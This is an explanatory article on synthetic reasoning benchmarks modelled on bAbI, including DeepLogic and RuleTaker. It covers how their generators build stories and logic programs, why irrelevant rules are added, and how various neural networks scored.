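# Synthetic reasoning benchmarks modelled on bAbI: how they are generated, why irrelevant rules are added, and what the scores show

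## bAbI: twenty question-answering tasks generated from a simulated world

bAbI is a set of twenty question-answering tasks that test whether a machine-learning system can draw simple conclusions from a short text. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, introduced the tasks at Facebook AI Research. A typical problem consists of a few sentences about people who walk between rooms and pick things up, followed by a question such as "Where is the football?". Nobody wrote these stories by hand. A program simulates a small world, turns the events into English sentences, and takes the answers from its own record of where everything is.

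bAbI is a synthetic benchmark, a shared test on which researchers compare systems and for which a program, called the generator, produces the problems and answers. Many later tests of reasoning in neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights) copy bAbI's method, and some deliberately add irrelevant rules to every problem.

### Why Weston and colleagues used invented stories

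Machine learning researchers used artificial data long before bAbI. The XOR problem, in which the right output is 1 exactly when two inputs differ, helped motivate neural networks, and artificial rings of points helped motivate algorithms that sort data into clusters.

By 2015 researchers were testing reading comprehension mostly with material that people had written. MCTest had 660 short stories with questions, and the Aristo project at the Allen Institute for AI used school science exams from fourth to twelfth grade. A single question in either could require a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to, make a deduction and apply some common sense, so a wrong answer didn't show which ability the system lacked. Right answers were also hard to interpret, because the best systems relied on hand-written patterns and on statistics from very large text collections, and Weston and colleagues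 doubted that such systems understood language at all. They wanted tasks simple enough that a failure would point to one missing ability.

They also worried that large real datasets steer researchers toward simple methods, which tend to beat elaborate ones when there is enough text. An N-gram model, for example, predicts the next word quite well from counts of short word sequences, but it is far from a model of meaning. An artificial task on which such methods fail gives researchers a reason to try something else.

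### The parts of a problem

In one sample from task 1, the easiest of the twenty, Mary goes to the bathroom, John goes to the hallway, and Mary then goes to the office. These three sentences are the context, the query is "Where is Mary?", and the label is the correct answer, "office". A system earns a point when its output matches the label.

Only the last of the three sentences is needed to answer the question. Weston and colleagues use the term "supporting fact" for a statement in the context that the answer depends on. Every other statement is a distractor. John's walk is a distractor because it concerns somebody else, and Mary's first walk is one because a later event made it out of date. Which statements are distractors depends on the question. If the question were "Where is John?", John's walk would be the supporting fact and both sentences about Mary would be distractors.

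A score means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, a short analysis of the data files, lists six rooms in task 1, so picking a room at random gives about 17% accuracy. On a yes/no task with evenly balanced answers, chance is 50%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore three times chance on task 1 but no better than guessing on task 6, which consists of yes/no questions.

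The same generator, with the same settings, produced the training questions and the separate test questions for each bAbI task, so the test is in-distribution. In task 1, for example, four people, five ways of phrasing "went to" and six rooms allow only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 different statements, from a vocabulary of 19 words. The 200 training stories contain about 2,000 statements, so a network will have seen practically every possible statement before the test begins. The test stories present these statements in new orders and combinations. An out-of-distribution test draws its problems from different settings, for example by asking for three-step routes after training on two-step ones.

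### How the generator makes a story

The simulation works like an old text adventure game, in which a player types short commands to move around and handle objects. Its world consists mainly of places, objects and people, each with a state. A person has a location, possessions and perhaps a condition such as hunger. An object has properties such as size and colour, and a place has neighbouring places in given directions.

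Ten commands change or inspect this world. A person can go to a place, get an object, get it out of another object, put it in or on something, give it to someone or drop it. The other four set an entity's state, look around, list possessions and examine an object. To keep events coherent, the program does not let anyone pick up an object that someone already holds, drop an object they do not have, or walk to a place that isn't connected to the one they are in. At each step, the program either follows a rule that the designers attached to the person (a hungry person may go looking for food) or, if they set no rule, executes a random valid command. Each task uses only the commands it needs. Task 1 uses *go* alone, and task 2 uses *go*, *get* and *drop*.

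The simulation produces a list of commands such as "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football", which a small automated grammar turns into English. *Get* can become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and *drop* can become "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". The grammar can also replace "Daniel" with "he" for the task on pronouns, and it adds expressions like "yesterday" for the task on time. The whole set of tasks uses only about 150 words, and a task typically involves four people, six places and three objects.

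The program generates a question about the state of the simulation (*where john?*) and looks up the answer. The exact procedure that computes a label is generally called the solver, and in bAbI it is little more than a lookup in the simulator's records. No human has to judge the right answer, so generating ten thousand labelled questions takes hardly more work than generating ten.

The generator that Facebook released is a rewrite of the original program. According to its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, it cannot reproduce the published files exactly, but its developers checked that results on its output are very similar. This version stores each event as a clause with a truth value, an actor, an action and its arguments. The clause (true, john, teleport, kitchen) records that John moved to the kitchen, and (false, john, drop, milk) that he did not drop the milk. Besides the state of the world,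 the program tracks what a reader could know from the lines so far. If the reader already knows that John is in the kitchen, the reader can infer from the line "John grabs the milk" that the milk is there too. Some properties are exclusive, so a reader who learns that John is in the garden also learns that he is not in the kitchen. The program records which lines supplied each piece of this knowledge and uses those line numbers as the supporting facts for a question. It writes the English last, picking at random among the sentence templates that fit the next clause.

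Unlike the fixed data files, the released version also lets users choose how many steps a route or size comparison requires and how often pronouns appear. They can also print bare symbols instead of English. These settings make it easy to produce out-of-distribution tests, but most researchers report scores on test sets that do not use them.

### "Where is the football?" worked by hand

The blog post *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks* reproduces a task 2 story from the data files. The table lists the story's six sentences and, after each, everything a reader can work out about the world.

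| | Sentence | John | Mary | Sandra | Football | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John moved to the bedroom. | bedroom | ? | ? | ? | |
| 2 | Mary grabbed the football there. | bedroom | ? | ? | with Mary | **yes** |
| 3 | Sandra journeyed to the bedroom. | bedroom | ? | bedroom | with Mary | |
| 4 | Sandra went back to the hallway. | bedroom | ? | hallway | with Mary | |
| 5 | Mary moved to the garden. | bedroom | garden | hallway | with Mary, so garden | |
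| 6 | Mary journeyed to the office. | bedroom | office | hallway | with Mary, so office | **yes** |

The data file then gives the query "Where is the football?", the label "office" and the numbers 2 and 6. No sentence mentions both the football and the office, so answering requires combining sentence 2, which links the football to Mary, with sentence 6, which places her in the office. The other four sentences are distractors. Sentence 5 is the most misleading because it is about Mary and was true until sentence 6.

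The generator seems to add "there" to pick-ups whether or not the text has named a place. For example, a story in a 2016 paper by Henaff, Weston and colleagues on a later network opens with Mary getting the milk "there". The word in sentence 2 may therefore not mean the bedroom, where John has just gone, so the table leaves Mary's position open until sentence 5. The answer is the same even if "there" does mean the bedroom.

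The same six sentences could serve other tasks. "Where is John?" is a task 1 question because it needs only sentence 1. "Where was the football before the office?" is a task 3 question and needs sentences 2, 5 and 6. The designers can therefore increase the number of facts a system must combine while keeping the world and everything else the same.

### One skill per task

Weston and colleagues took their main design principle from software testing, in which programmers write many small tests that each check one behaviour, so that a failed test shows where the fault lies. Each bAbI task should likewise test one aspect of behaviour as simply as possible and depend as little as possible on the others. The separation is not complete, since task 9, on negation, presupposes the yes/no questions of task 6.

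Each answer is a single word or a list of words, so it can be scored as right or wrong. The training questions for each task should contain any common sense needed to answer its test questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, is also easy to score, but it tests background knowledge from outside the text and supplies no training data. Any adult who reads the language should be able to solve the bAbI tasks without training in logic or linguistics.

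| Skill | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining facts about who and what is where | 1, 2, 3 (one, two, three supporting facts) | Where was the apple before the kitchen? *office* |
| Telling subject from object | 4 (two arguments), 5 (three arguments) | Who gave the cake to Fred? *Mary* |
| Yes/no answers, counting, listing | 6, 7, 8 | How many objects is Daniel holding? *two* |
| Negation and uncertainty | 9, 10 | Is John in the classroom? *maybe* |
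| Pronouns and joint subjects | 11, 12, 13 | "Daniel and Sandra" went out, then "they" went on: where is Daniel? *garden* |
| Order of events from time expressions | 14 | Where was Julie before the park? *school* |
| Passing properties between members of a kind | 15 (deduction), 16 (induction) | Lily is a white swan and Greg is a swan: what colour is Greg? *white* |
| Position, size and routes | 17, 18, 19 | How do you go from den to kitchen? *west, north* |
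| Motives | 20 | Why did John go to the kitchen? *hungry* |

Weston and colleagues wanted one model to handle all twenty tasks without separate tuning for each, and then to perform well on real text. They also wanted to test learning, and noted that hand-written solutions might well succeed but would miss the purpose. To discourage reliance on outside knowledge of English, they also released the tasks in Hindi and in a "shuffled" version that no human can read. The shuffled version scrambles the letters of the words but keeps the word order, according to the dataset card in ATYUN's *babi qa*. A method that learns the language from the training questions alone should score about equally on all three versions.

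### What "noiseless" means

Weston and colleagues describe all the tasks as noiseless, which refers to the labels. The text is supposed to determine the answer, and the stored label is supposed to be that answer, so a careful reader could score 100%. Most of the stories are still full of irrelevant material. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) call the unneeded statements "irrelevant distractors" and put the longest contexts at 320 sentences, while even a task 3 question depends on only three.

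The claim holds up well, with a few exceptions. The system in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) disagreed with the stored labels on only two test questions across all twenty tasks, both in task 5. In one, Bill gives Mary a football and later an apple. The question is what Bill gave to Mary, and the label is "football". The system answered "apple", which is just as defensible.

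Task 16, on induction, has a larger problem. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, estimate that about 6% of its problems allow more than one answer. In their example, Greg, Julius, Lily and Brian are all frogs, Julius is green, Lily and Brian are grey, and the question asks for Greg's colour. The label is "gray", the colour of the majority, but in other cases the label is not the answer with the most support. If the choice among defensible answers were arbitrary, no system could get much beyond 97% on this task. Yet several networks have scored between 99.7% and 100%, which suggests that the labels follow a pattern that a network can learn from the training questions. *Knowledge-driven Natural Language Understanding of English Text and its Applications* (2021) describes a logic-based system that finds every correct answer in such cases, where bAbI stores only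 one. The paper treats learned systems' agreement with these labels as a sign of shallow understanding.

### The first results

Weston and colleagues trained each system on 1,000 questions per task, tested it on another 1,000, and counted a task as passed if accuracy was at least 95%. They say that both the 95% threshold and the number of training questions are arbitrary.

The bAbI paper compares several kinds of system. An N-gram classifier collects short word sequences from the story sentences that share a word with the question, and learns which answers go with them. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the story word by word and updates an internal state as it goes. Both learned from questions and answers alone. A memory network stores each sentence separately, finds the one that best matches the question, then finds the one that best matches the question and that sentence together,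 and finally ranks the possible answer words. The relevant sentences, called supporting facts, were marked for it during training but not during the test. The best variant added a variable number of search steps, some sensitivity to word order, and a nonlinear matching function.

| Accuracy (%), 1,000 training questions | N-grams | LSTM | Original memory network | Best memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
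| 1: one supporting fact | 36 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 4: two-argument relations | 50 | 61 | 71 | 100 |
| 6: yes/no questions | 49 | 48 | 47 | 100 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 46 | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| 19: path finding | 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| Mean of all twenty | 34 | 49 | 75 | 93 |

The LSTM averaged 49% and passed no tasks, while the best memory network averaged 93% and passed sixteen. The scores are not directly comparable because only the memory network was trained with the supporting facts labelled, a form of help that Weston and colleagues called far stronger than is typically realistic.

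Many of the failures pointed to specific faults in the model, as the designers had hoped. The original memory network always retrieved exactly two sentences, so it could not answer questions that need three. It ignored word order, so it treated "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" as the same question. Weston and colleagues expected both of these failures, but not the one on yes/no questions. They later worked out that the network's linear matching function could not relate the question, the supporting fact and the word "yes" together. Repairing each fault brought the corresponding task to 100%. The network still failed at positional reasoning and path finding, even with 10,000 training questions. Weston and colleagues suspected that these two tasks need a general search procedure, which the network lacked.

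Low baseline scores deserve some caution, because the LSTM result published in 2015 was not the best a plain recurrent network could do. The football blog post reports that a similarly simple recurrent network, trained under the same conditions, got 91% on task 18, size reasoning, where the published LSTM had 52%. The post looks for the cause and reports that only 654 of the 1,000 training questions in that task were distinct. In task 4, 124 problems appeared in both the training set and the test set, about 13% of the distinct problems. None of task 18's test problems appeared in its training set, so the high score there remains unexplained.

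### How later networks came to pass all twenty

The first step was to do without the marked supporting facts. The memory network of 2015 made a hard choice of one sentence at each search step, and training cannot pass an error signal back through a hard choice. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the choice with a weighted average. Their network turns the query into a vector *u* and each sentence *i* into a vector *m_i*, and computes a weight for every sentence:

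*p_i* = exp(*u* · *m_i*) / Σ_j exp(*u* · *m_j*)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A second set of sentence vectors *c_i*, averaged with these weights, gives an output *o* = Σ_i *p_i* *c_i*, and the sum *u* + *o* is the query for the next round, or "hop". Every operation is smooth, so the network can learn all its parameters from the final answers alone. With 1,000 training questions per task and one network for all tasks, the error on task 2, which needs two facts, was 62% with one hop and 16% with two. On one task 2 story, the network put nearly all its weight on the two supporting facts in turn, although it had not been told during training which facts were relevant.

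This network passed nine tasks with 1,000 training questions each, and a larger version passed seventeen with 10,000. Training on 10,000 questions per task became usual, although bAbI's designers had wanted to reduce the number of examples needed. *Universal Transformers* (2018), a paper on another network design, still stresses in its appendix that a model must be data-efficient to do well with only 1,000 examples.

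*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to report passing all twenty tasks. Instead of storing the story, its Recurrent Entity Network keeps a fixed set of memory slots, twenty in these experiments, and updates them as it reads each sentence. A gate lets a slot change when the new sentence matches the slot's key (for instance "Mary") or its current content, so a slot for the ball can change when Mary moves, provided it already records that Mary has the ball. In one experiment, Henaff and colleagues tied each slot to a particular word and inspected the slots after a story. The slots for all four people and both objects pointed to the right rooms, including those the question did not concern. This is fairly direct evidence that the network tracked the world state, though in this version the researchers had decided in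 advance which entity each slot should follow.

Henaff and colleagues got their result by training a separate network on 10,000 questions for each task and keeping the best of ten runs, as judged on held-out training data. With 1,000 questions per task, the network failed fifteen tasks, and they called that setting an open problem. When they trained one network on all tasks together, even the best of five runs got 52% of the induction questions wrong. In 2018, Jahrens and Martinetz, also using 10,000 questions per task, trained a single network on all the tasks together, and it passed all twenty with no selection among runs. Their network compares sentences in pairs and then compares the results of those comparisons. Earlier networks had passed eighteen or nineteen tasks under the same conditions.

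| Network | Training questions per task | One network for all tasks | Tasks passed | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best memory network, with supporting facts (2015) | 1,000 | no | 16 | 6.7% |
| End-to-end memory network (2015) | 1,000 | no | 9 | 13.9% |
| End-to-end memory network, larger (2015) | 10,000 | no | 17 | 4.2% |
| Recurrent Entity Network (2016) | 1,000 | no | 5 | 29.6% |
| Recurrent Entity Network (2016) | 10,000 | no | 20 | 0.5% |
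| Multi-layer Relation Network (2018) | 10,000 | yes | 20 | 0.3% |

Systems that were given some of the rules found bAbI easier from early on. In November 2015, Searle and Bingham-Walker reported in *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence* a mean error of 0.6% for a method that stores each story as a graph. They had given it the vocabulary, sorted into classes such as names and places, and the role of words like "to" and "from". Training took about a second on a laptop. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model. It averaged 80% when it answered the questions directly after a few examples, and 86% when the examples included worked reasoning. The average rose to 99.99% when the model only translated the sentences into logical facts and a logic program with hand-written rules derived the answers. So bAbI is easy for a system that already has the rules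 of its world, and the tasks mostly measure whether a system can learn those rules from examples. Some methods still fail to do this. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) pairs language models with a program that searches for logical rules to fit the examples, and it left tasks 2, 3 and 5 unsolved, mainly because there were too many candidate rules to search.

For neural networks with plenty of training data, bAbI had stopped being informative well before then. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) tested a range of published question-answering designs on bAbI and on SQuAD, a large set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, to see whether the two tests rank the designs alike. With 9,000 training questions per bAbI task, many of the designs scored 100%, so bAbI could not reproduce the progress that the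 same designs had shown on SQuAD.

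## Generating reasoning problems from logic programs

bAbI's stories leave the rules of their world unstated, for example that whoever goes to a place is then in that place. Such a rule holds in every story, so a network has to learn it only once. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, point out one exception, task 15, where the text itself gives a rule ("Sheep are afraid of wolves") and a fact ("Gertrude is a sheep") and asks what Gertrude is afraid of. Even there, a single application of a single rule is enough.

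Some later benchmarks state all the rules in each problem and change them from one problem to the next. A network therefore cannot memorise the rules and has to learn how to apply whatever rules it is given. Two of these benchmarks, DeepLogic and RuleTaker, generate their problems as logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules from which a solver can derive further facts.

### The parts of a logic program

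This small program is about birds:

```
1  can_fly(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
2  bird(X) :- robin(X).
3  bird(X) :- penguin(X).
4  robin(ada).
5  penguin(bo).
```

Lines 4 and 5 are facts, meaning that Ada is a robin and Bo is a penguin. In `robin(ada)`, `robin` is a predicate, the name of a property or relation, and `ada` is a constant, the name of a particular thing. Predicates can also relate two things, as in `likes(ada,bo)`. Lines 1 to 3 are rules, and the sign `:-` means "if". The head, to the left of the sign, is the rule's conclusion, and the body, to the right, lists the conditions. `X` is a variable, which can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing throughout a rule.

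Suppose the query is `can_fly(ada)`. A solver that uses backward chaining starts from the query and looks for a fact or a rule head that matches it. The head of rule 1 matches if `X` is `ada`. Finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical is called unification. For example, `o(V,V)` unifies with `o(d,d)` but not with `o(b,d)`, since `V` can't be both `b` and `d`. The solver then checks the rule's two conditions. It proves `bird(ada)` through rule 2 and the fact on line 4. It tries to derive `penguin(ada)` and can't, so it counts `not penguin(ada)` as true, which is called negation as failure. The query succeeds. Its reasoning depth, the number of rule applications in the shortest proof, is two. `can_fly(bo)` fails because `penguin(bo)` is a fact.

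Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from the facts. The solver applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here it derives `bird(ada)` and `bird(bo)`, and then `can_fly(ada)`. Negation complicates this, because the solver has to finish deriving penguins before it can rely on `not penguin(X)`. Some programs have no such order, for example one in which `p` holds if `q` doesn't and `q` holds if `p` doesn't. Programs that do have one are called stratified, and generators try to keep only those, so that every query has a definite answer.

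The program contains nothing about a third bird, Cy. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the solver cannot derive is false, so the label for `can_fly(cy)` is "false". Under an open-world reading, the label would be "unknown". The Allen Institute for AI (2020) offers both versions in ProofWriter, a successor to RuleTaker. The closed-world convention can clash with ordinary English. Clark and colleagues give the example of a context containing only "If my car does not have gas then it is not working." Nothing proves that the car has gas, so the correct label for "My car is not working" is "true", though few readers would draw that conclusion.

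### DeepLogic's twelve tasks

*DeepLogic* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2018) applied bAbI's idea of one skill per task to logic programs. Each problem has a program as its context, a query without variables, and a label of 1 if the query follows from the program and 0 if it doesn't. The twelve tasks build on one another, and each program contains the simplest rules that exercise the task's skill.

The table shows a sample from each task, reduced to the lines that determine the answer. The full samples also contain noise rules, which cannot change the answer.

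| Task | Relevant lines | True query | False query, and why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | `e(l)`, `i(u)`, `n(d)` | `e(l)` | `i(d)`: `i` holds of `u`, not `d` |
| 2. Unification | `o(V,V)` | `o(d,d)` | `o(b,d)`: `V` can't be both |
| 3. One step | `g(L,S) :- x(S,L)`, `x(a,m)` | `g(m,a)` | `g(a,m)`: needs `x(m,a)` |
| 4. Two steps | `x(G,B) :- k(G,B)`, `k(Z,V) :- g(Z,V)`, `g(k,k)`, `e(k,s)` | `x(k,k)` | `x(k,s)`: needs `g(k,s)`, but only `e(k,s)` is there |
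| 5. Three steps | `v(t,i)`, `a(W,F) :- v(F,W)`, `b(A,L) :- a(A,L)`, `p(P,R) :- b(R,P)` | `p(t,i)` | `p(i,t)`: needs `v(i,t)` |
| 6. AND | `f(P,U) :- b(P), p(U)`, `b(x)`, `p(x)`, `p(y)` | `f(x,x)` | `f(y,x)`: no `b(y)` |
| 7. OR | `e(D,X) :- n(D,X)`, `e(D,X) :- w(D,X)`, `e(w,y)`, `n(n,j)`, `r(i,j)` | `e(n,j)` | `e(i,j)`: only `r(i,j)` is there |
| 8. Transitivity | `f(A,W) :- q(A,P), d(P,W)`, `d(t,j)`, `q(h,t)`, `d(n,g)`, `q(d,m)` | `f(h,j)` | `f(d,g)`: `m` and `n` differ |
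| 9. One step, negated | `s(X,J) :- not p(J,X)`, `p(e,x)` | `s(e,x)` | `s(x,e)`: `p(e,x)` is a fact |
| 10. Two steps, negated | `r(C) :- not o(C)`, `o(P) :- l(P)`, `l(o)` | `r(u)` | `r(o)`: `l(o)` gives `o(o)` |
| 11. AND, negated | `b(G,B) :- not i(G), u(B)`, `i(w)`, `u(a)` | `b(a,a)` | `b(w,a)`: `i(w)` is a fact |
| 12. OR, negated | `y(Z) :- not e(Z)`, `y(Z) :- b(Z)`, `y(r)`, `e(d)`, `b(m)` | `y(a)` | `y(d)`: `e(d)` is a fact, and nothing else gives `y(d)` |

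Most of the false queries nearly match something in the program. In task 4, the program contains the right pair of constants, `k` and `s`, but under the wrong predicate. In task 1, `i` and `d` both occur, but not together. A network that only checks whether the parts of the query appear somewhere in the program would get these wrong.

The generator varies why a query fails. In task 1, it chooses at random whether the constant is wrong, the predicate is wrong or the query is missing from the program, and a query can fail for several of these reasons at once. The multi-step tasks add swapped variables as another cause. In the AND task, the generator picks one of the two conditions and makes it fail. The negated tasks reverse the construction, because a true query needs a sub-proof that fails and a false query needs one that succeeds.

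Transitivity differs from the earlier tasks because its rule contains a variable, `P`, that appears only in the body. Logicians call such a variable existential because the rule requires only that some suitable value exists. To prove `f(h,j)`, a solver has to find a constant missing from the query, here `t`, that links `q(h,t)` to `d(t,j)`. The task's name is a little loose, because a truly transitive relation, such as "is an ancestor of", needs a rule that uses its head predicate in its body, and Cingillioglu and Russo's poster on *DeepLogic* rules out such recursion.

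### Building a two-step problem by hand

A two-step problem takes only a few random choices. First pick three predicates, say `kd`, `m` and `rw`, and let each take two arguments. Then chain them together:

```
kd(X,Y) :- m(Y,X).
m(X,Y)  :- rw(X,Y).
```

The first rule swaps its variables. DeepLogic's generator does this occasionally, at any point in the chain, so that a network has to keep track of which constant goes in which position. The generator then picks two constants, `a` and `tz`, and makes `kd(a,tz)` the true query. The first rule reduces the query to `m(tz,a)` and the second reduces that to `rw(tz,a)`, so adding the fact `rw(tz,a)` completes the proof. The label is therefore known to be 1 without running a solver.

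For the false query, pick two more constants, `h` and `q`, and ask `kd(h,q)`. The same two rules reduce it to `rw(q,h)`, so the query fails as long as that fact is absent. The generator can leave it out in several ways:

| Type of failure | What the program contains in place of `rw(q,h)` |
|---|---|
| Wrong constant | `rw(q,e)` |
| Wrong predicate | `bn(q,h)` |
| Missing fact | nothing |
| Swapped variables | `rw(h,q)` |

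With the swapped version, the finished program has four lines:

```
m(X,Y)  :- rw(X,Y).
rw(h,q).
kd(X,Y) :- m(Y,X).
rw(tz,a).

? kd(a,tz).  1
? kd(h,q).   0
```

Cingillioglu and Russo shuffle the lines of each program during training, so a network can't rely on their position. Guessing scores 50% because each program has one true and one false query.

### Why the names are random letters

Names like `kd` and `tz` have no meaning, so a network can't use anything it has learned about birds or penguins. The label depends only on which symbols are identical and how the rules connect them. Ordinary word representations would be unsuitable because they place words with similar uses close together, whereas two constants in a logic program are either the same or different. Cingillioglu and Russo therefore feed the network single characters and treat every name as unique.

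Random strings also let the generator produce far more statements than a network could memorise. In training, names have one or two lower-case letters, which allows 26 + 26² = 702 names and about 346 million facts with two arguments. bAbI's task 1 has 120 statements, which a network could memorise. The designers can also use longer names at test time to produce symbols that no training program contained.

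The drawback is that a network has to learn to read names and reason with them at the same time, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either.

### How the DeepLogic networks scored

Cingillioglu and Russo's own network, called Iterative Memory Attention, imitates backward chaining. A recurrent network reads each atom (a predicate with its arguments) character by character and turns it into a vector. The network also keeps a state vector, which starts out as the vector for the query. In each round it compares the state with the head of every rule and gives rule *i* a weight *a_i*. It then runs a second recurrent network, which starts from the current state, over the atoms of each rule and gets a result *u_i*. The new state is the weighted sum

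Σ_i *a_i* *u_i*

and after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in training, an output layer turns the state into a probability that the query is true. Like the memory networks for bAbI, it learns from labels alone. Its weights usually follow the order of backward chaining: first the rule whose head matches the query, then the rules for that rule's conditions. With some changes to the design and the training, Cingillioglu and Russo also got a version that worked forward from the facts.

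They trained each network on 20,000 programs per task and tested it on several sets of 10,000 programs per task. The "easy" set has names of up to four characters, twice the maximum in training, and some added irrelevant rules. The table, from Nuri Cingillioglu's 2019 slides on *DeepLogic*, gives accuracy on that set for networks trained on all tasks together. MAC and DMN are earlier networks that also reread the context several times, but they compress each rule into a single vector. The last column is the best of three versions of the new network. Each score is from the best of three training runs.

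| Accuracy (%), easy set | LSTM | MAC | DMN | Iterative Memory Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 61 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Unification | 53 | 86 | 87 | 90 |
| One step | 57 | 90 | 74 | 98 |
| Two steps | 56 | 81 | 67 | 95 |
| Three steps | 57 | 78 | 77 | 94 |
| AND | 65 | 84 | 80 | 95 |
| OR | 62 | 85 | 87 | 97 |
| Transitivity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One step, negated | 58 | 92 | 79 | 98 |
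| Two steps, negated | 57 | 83 | 85 | 96 |
| AND, negated | 55 | 82 | 84 | 92 |
| OR, negated | 53 | 74 | 75 | 86 |
| Mean | 57 | 81 | 79 | 91 |

The LSTM did little better than guessing. The new network would pass seven of the twelve tasks by bAbI's 95% standard, while a solver would get all twelve right. Cingillioglu and Russo concluded that the lack of robust results on such simple programs was a reason to combine neural networks with symbolic systems instead of replacing one with the other.

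Every network scored between 50% and 52% on transitivity, including the versions not shown in the table and those trained on the tasks in stages. Cingillioglu and Russo guess that the networks had never had to bind an existential variable to a constant longer than two characters and failed to generalise to longer ones.

There is some support for this. In the first version of the paper, where test names were no longer than training names, two of eight combinations of network and training schedule reached 84% and 85% on transitivity. The other six scored between 50% and 58%, so names of familiar length were not enough for most of them. *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2019) later trained a different network on programs from the same generator, with all names a single character long. With 10,000 programs per task, the network's error on transitivity was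 40% when it learned from labels alone and 5% when it was also trained on which rules to attend to. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the two facts that share a constant. The experiments used different networks and training data, so they don't settle how much the length of names contributed.

*Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* (2022) adapted the DeepLogic network to rules written in English by replacing its character input with word vectors and changing how it weights the rules. On problems whose rules crowdworkers had paraphrased, the adapted network was second only to RoBERTa-Large, a much larger model pre-trained on ordinary text, while a plain LSTM failed again.

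### RuleTaker: write the theory first

Clark and colleagues' RuleTaker generator randomly samples a set of facts and rules, which they call a theory, derives what follows from it, and only then chooses the questions.

The generator first draws a small vocabulary, for instance two to four names and one to five attributes such as "kind" or "rough". Because so few names recur often, rules are more likely to connect. The generator then writes up to sixteen facts and up to nine rules, each with one or two conditions. The first condition usually begins with a variable and otherwise with a name, and later parts of the rule must reuse a variable or name that has already appeared. Each rule therefore has at most one variable, which keeps the English fluent but makes it impossible to state DeepLogic's transitivity rule.

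Next, a solver derives everything that follows from the theory by forward chaining and records the proofs. The generator discards any theory that is inconsistent, isn't stratified or doesn't reach the required reasoning depth, and tries again. A few bad theories with negation still got through, and *ruletaker*, the Allen Institute for AI's rewritten version of the generator with a different solver, raises an error on them.

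The documentation of that rewritten version includes a sample theory with six facts and seven rules. Among them are these three statements:

- Lion likes cow.
- If X likes cow then X is cold.
- If X is cold then X is nice.

These imply that the lion is cold, at depth one, and nice, at depth two. By another rule, anything nice and cold is green, so the lion is also green, at depth three. Nothing else follows. There are eight animals in the facts and eight attributes in the rules, so there are 64 possible statements of the form "the cow is red", and only three are true. If the generator picked questions at random, a network could score about 95% by always answering "false".

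Clark and colleagues avoid this by choosing questions in matched groups. At every depth from zero up to the maximum, where depth zero means that the fact is already in the text, the generator produces four questions:

| Source of the question | Example from the lion theory | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows | The lion is nice. | true |
| The negation of a fact that follows | The lion is not nice. | false |
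| A fact that does not follow | The lion is red. | false |
| The negation of a fact that does not follow | The lion is not red. | true |

A theory with a maximum depth of three yields up to sixteen questions, half of them true. The word "not" doesn't indicate the answer, since it appears equally often in true and false questions. For a fact that doesn't follow, the generator assigns a depth based on how far the attempted proof gets before it fails.

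Finally, simple templates turn the logic into English. A rule with two conditions may become "If someone is young and round then they are kind", and a rule about a single attribute may become "All rough people are green". Clark and colleagues made five such datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of zero, one, two, three and five.

RoBERTa-Large scored over 99% on test questions from the same settings as its training data, helped by the English words in the problems. When Clark and colleagues consistently replaced each word in the depth-three dataset with a random one, the logic stayed the same but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. DeepLogic's problems use meaningless symbols, so a network can't get this help from them.

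### What each order of construction controls

When a generator builds the proof first, as DeepLogic's does, the designers decide which skill each problem needs, how many steps it takes and why the false query fails. They can then test one skill at a time, and they could generate a fifty-step proof as easily as a two-step one. But the problems vary little. Every transitivity problem has the same structure of one rule and two matching facts, and a false query can fail only in the ways the designers programmed.

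Generating the theory first lets designers control its size, its vocabulary and the mix of labels, but not the proofs. Their shapes depend on the random rules, and one fact may have several alternative proofs. Deep proofs are harder to get, because most small random theories contain none and the generator has to discard those theories. Random generation can also leave gaps in the training data. Clark and colleagues traced errors on hand-written problems about electrical circuits to a type of false question that was very rare in training because of how the generator built its rules.

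Even with equal numbers of true and false problems, a dataset can contain other clues to the answer. If true problems tended to be longer, length alone would help to predict the label. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018) introduced a dataset that avoids this by reusing formulas. One formula entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. The generator finds two pairs such that *A₁* entails *B₁* and *A₂* entails *B₂*, but *A₁* does not entail *B₂* and *A₂* does not entail *B₁*. All four combinations go into the dataset, so each formula appears in one true problem and one false one, and no formula on its own helps to predict the label.

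Generators can also hide the rule and have the model work it out. The generator in *SLR* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, creates a rule and a logic program for checking answers, then writes a prompt for this task. Because a rule can be written correctly in many ways, the solver has to test the model's proposed rule rather than just compare it with a stored label.

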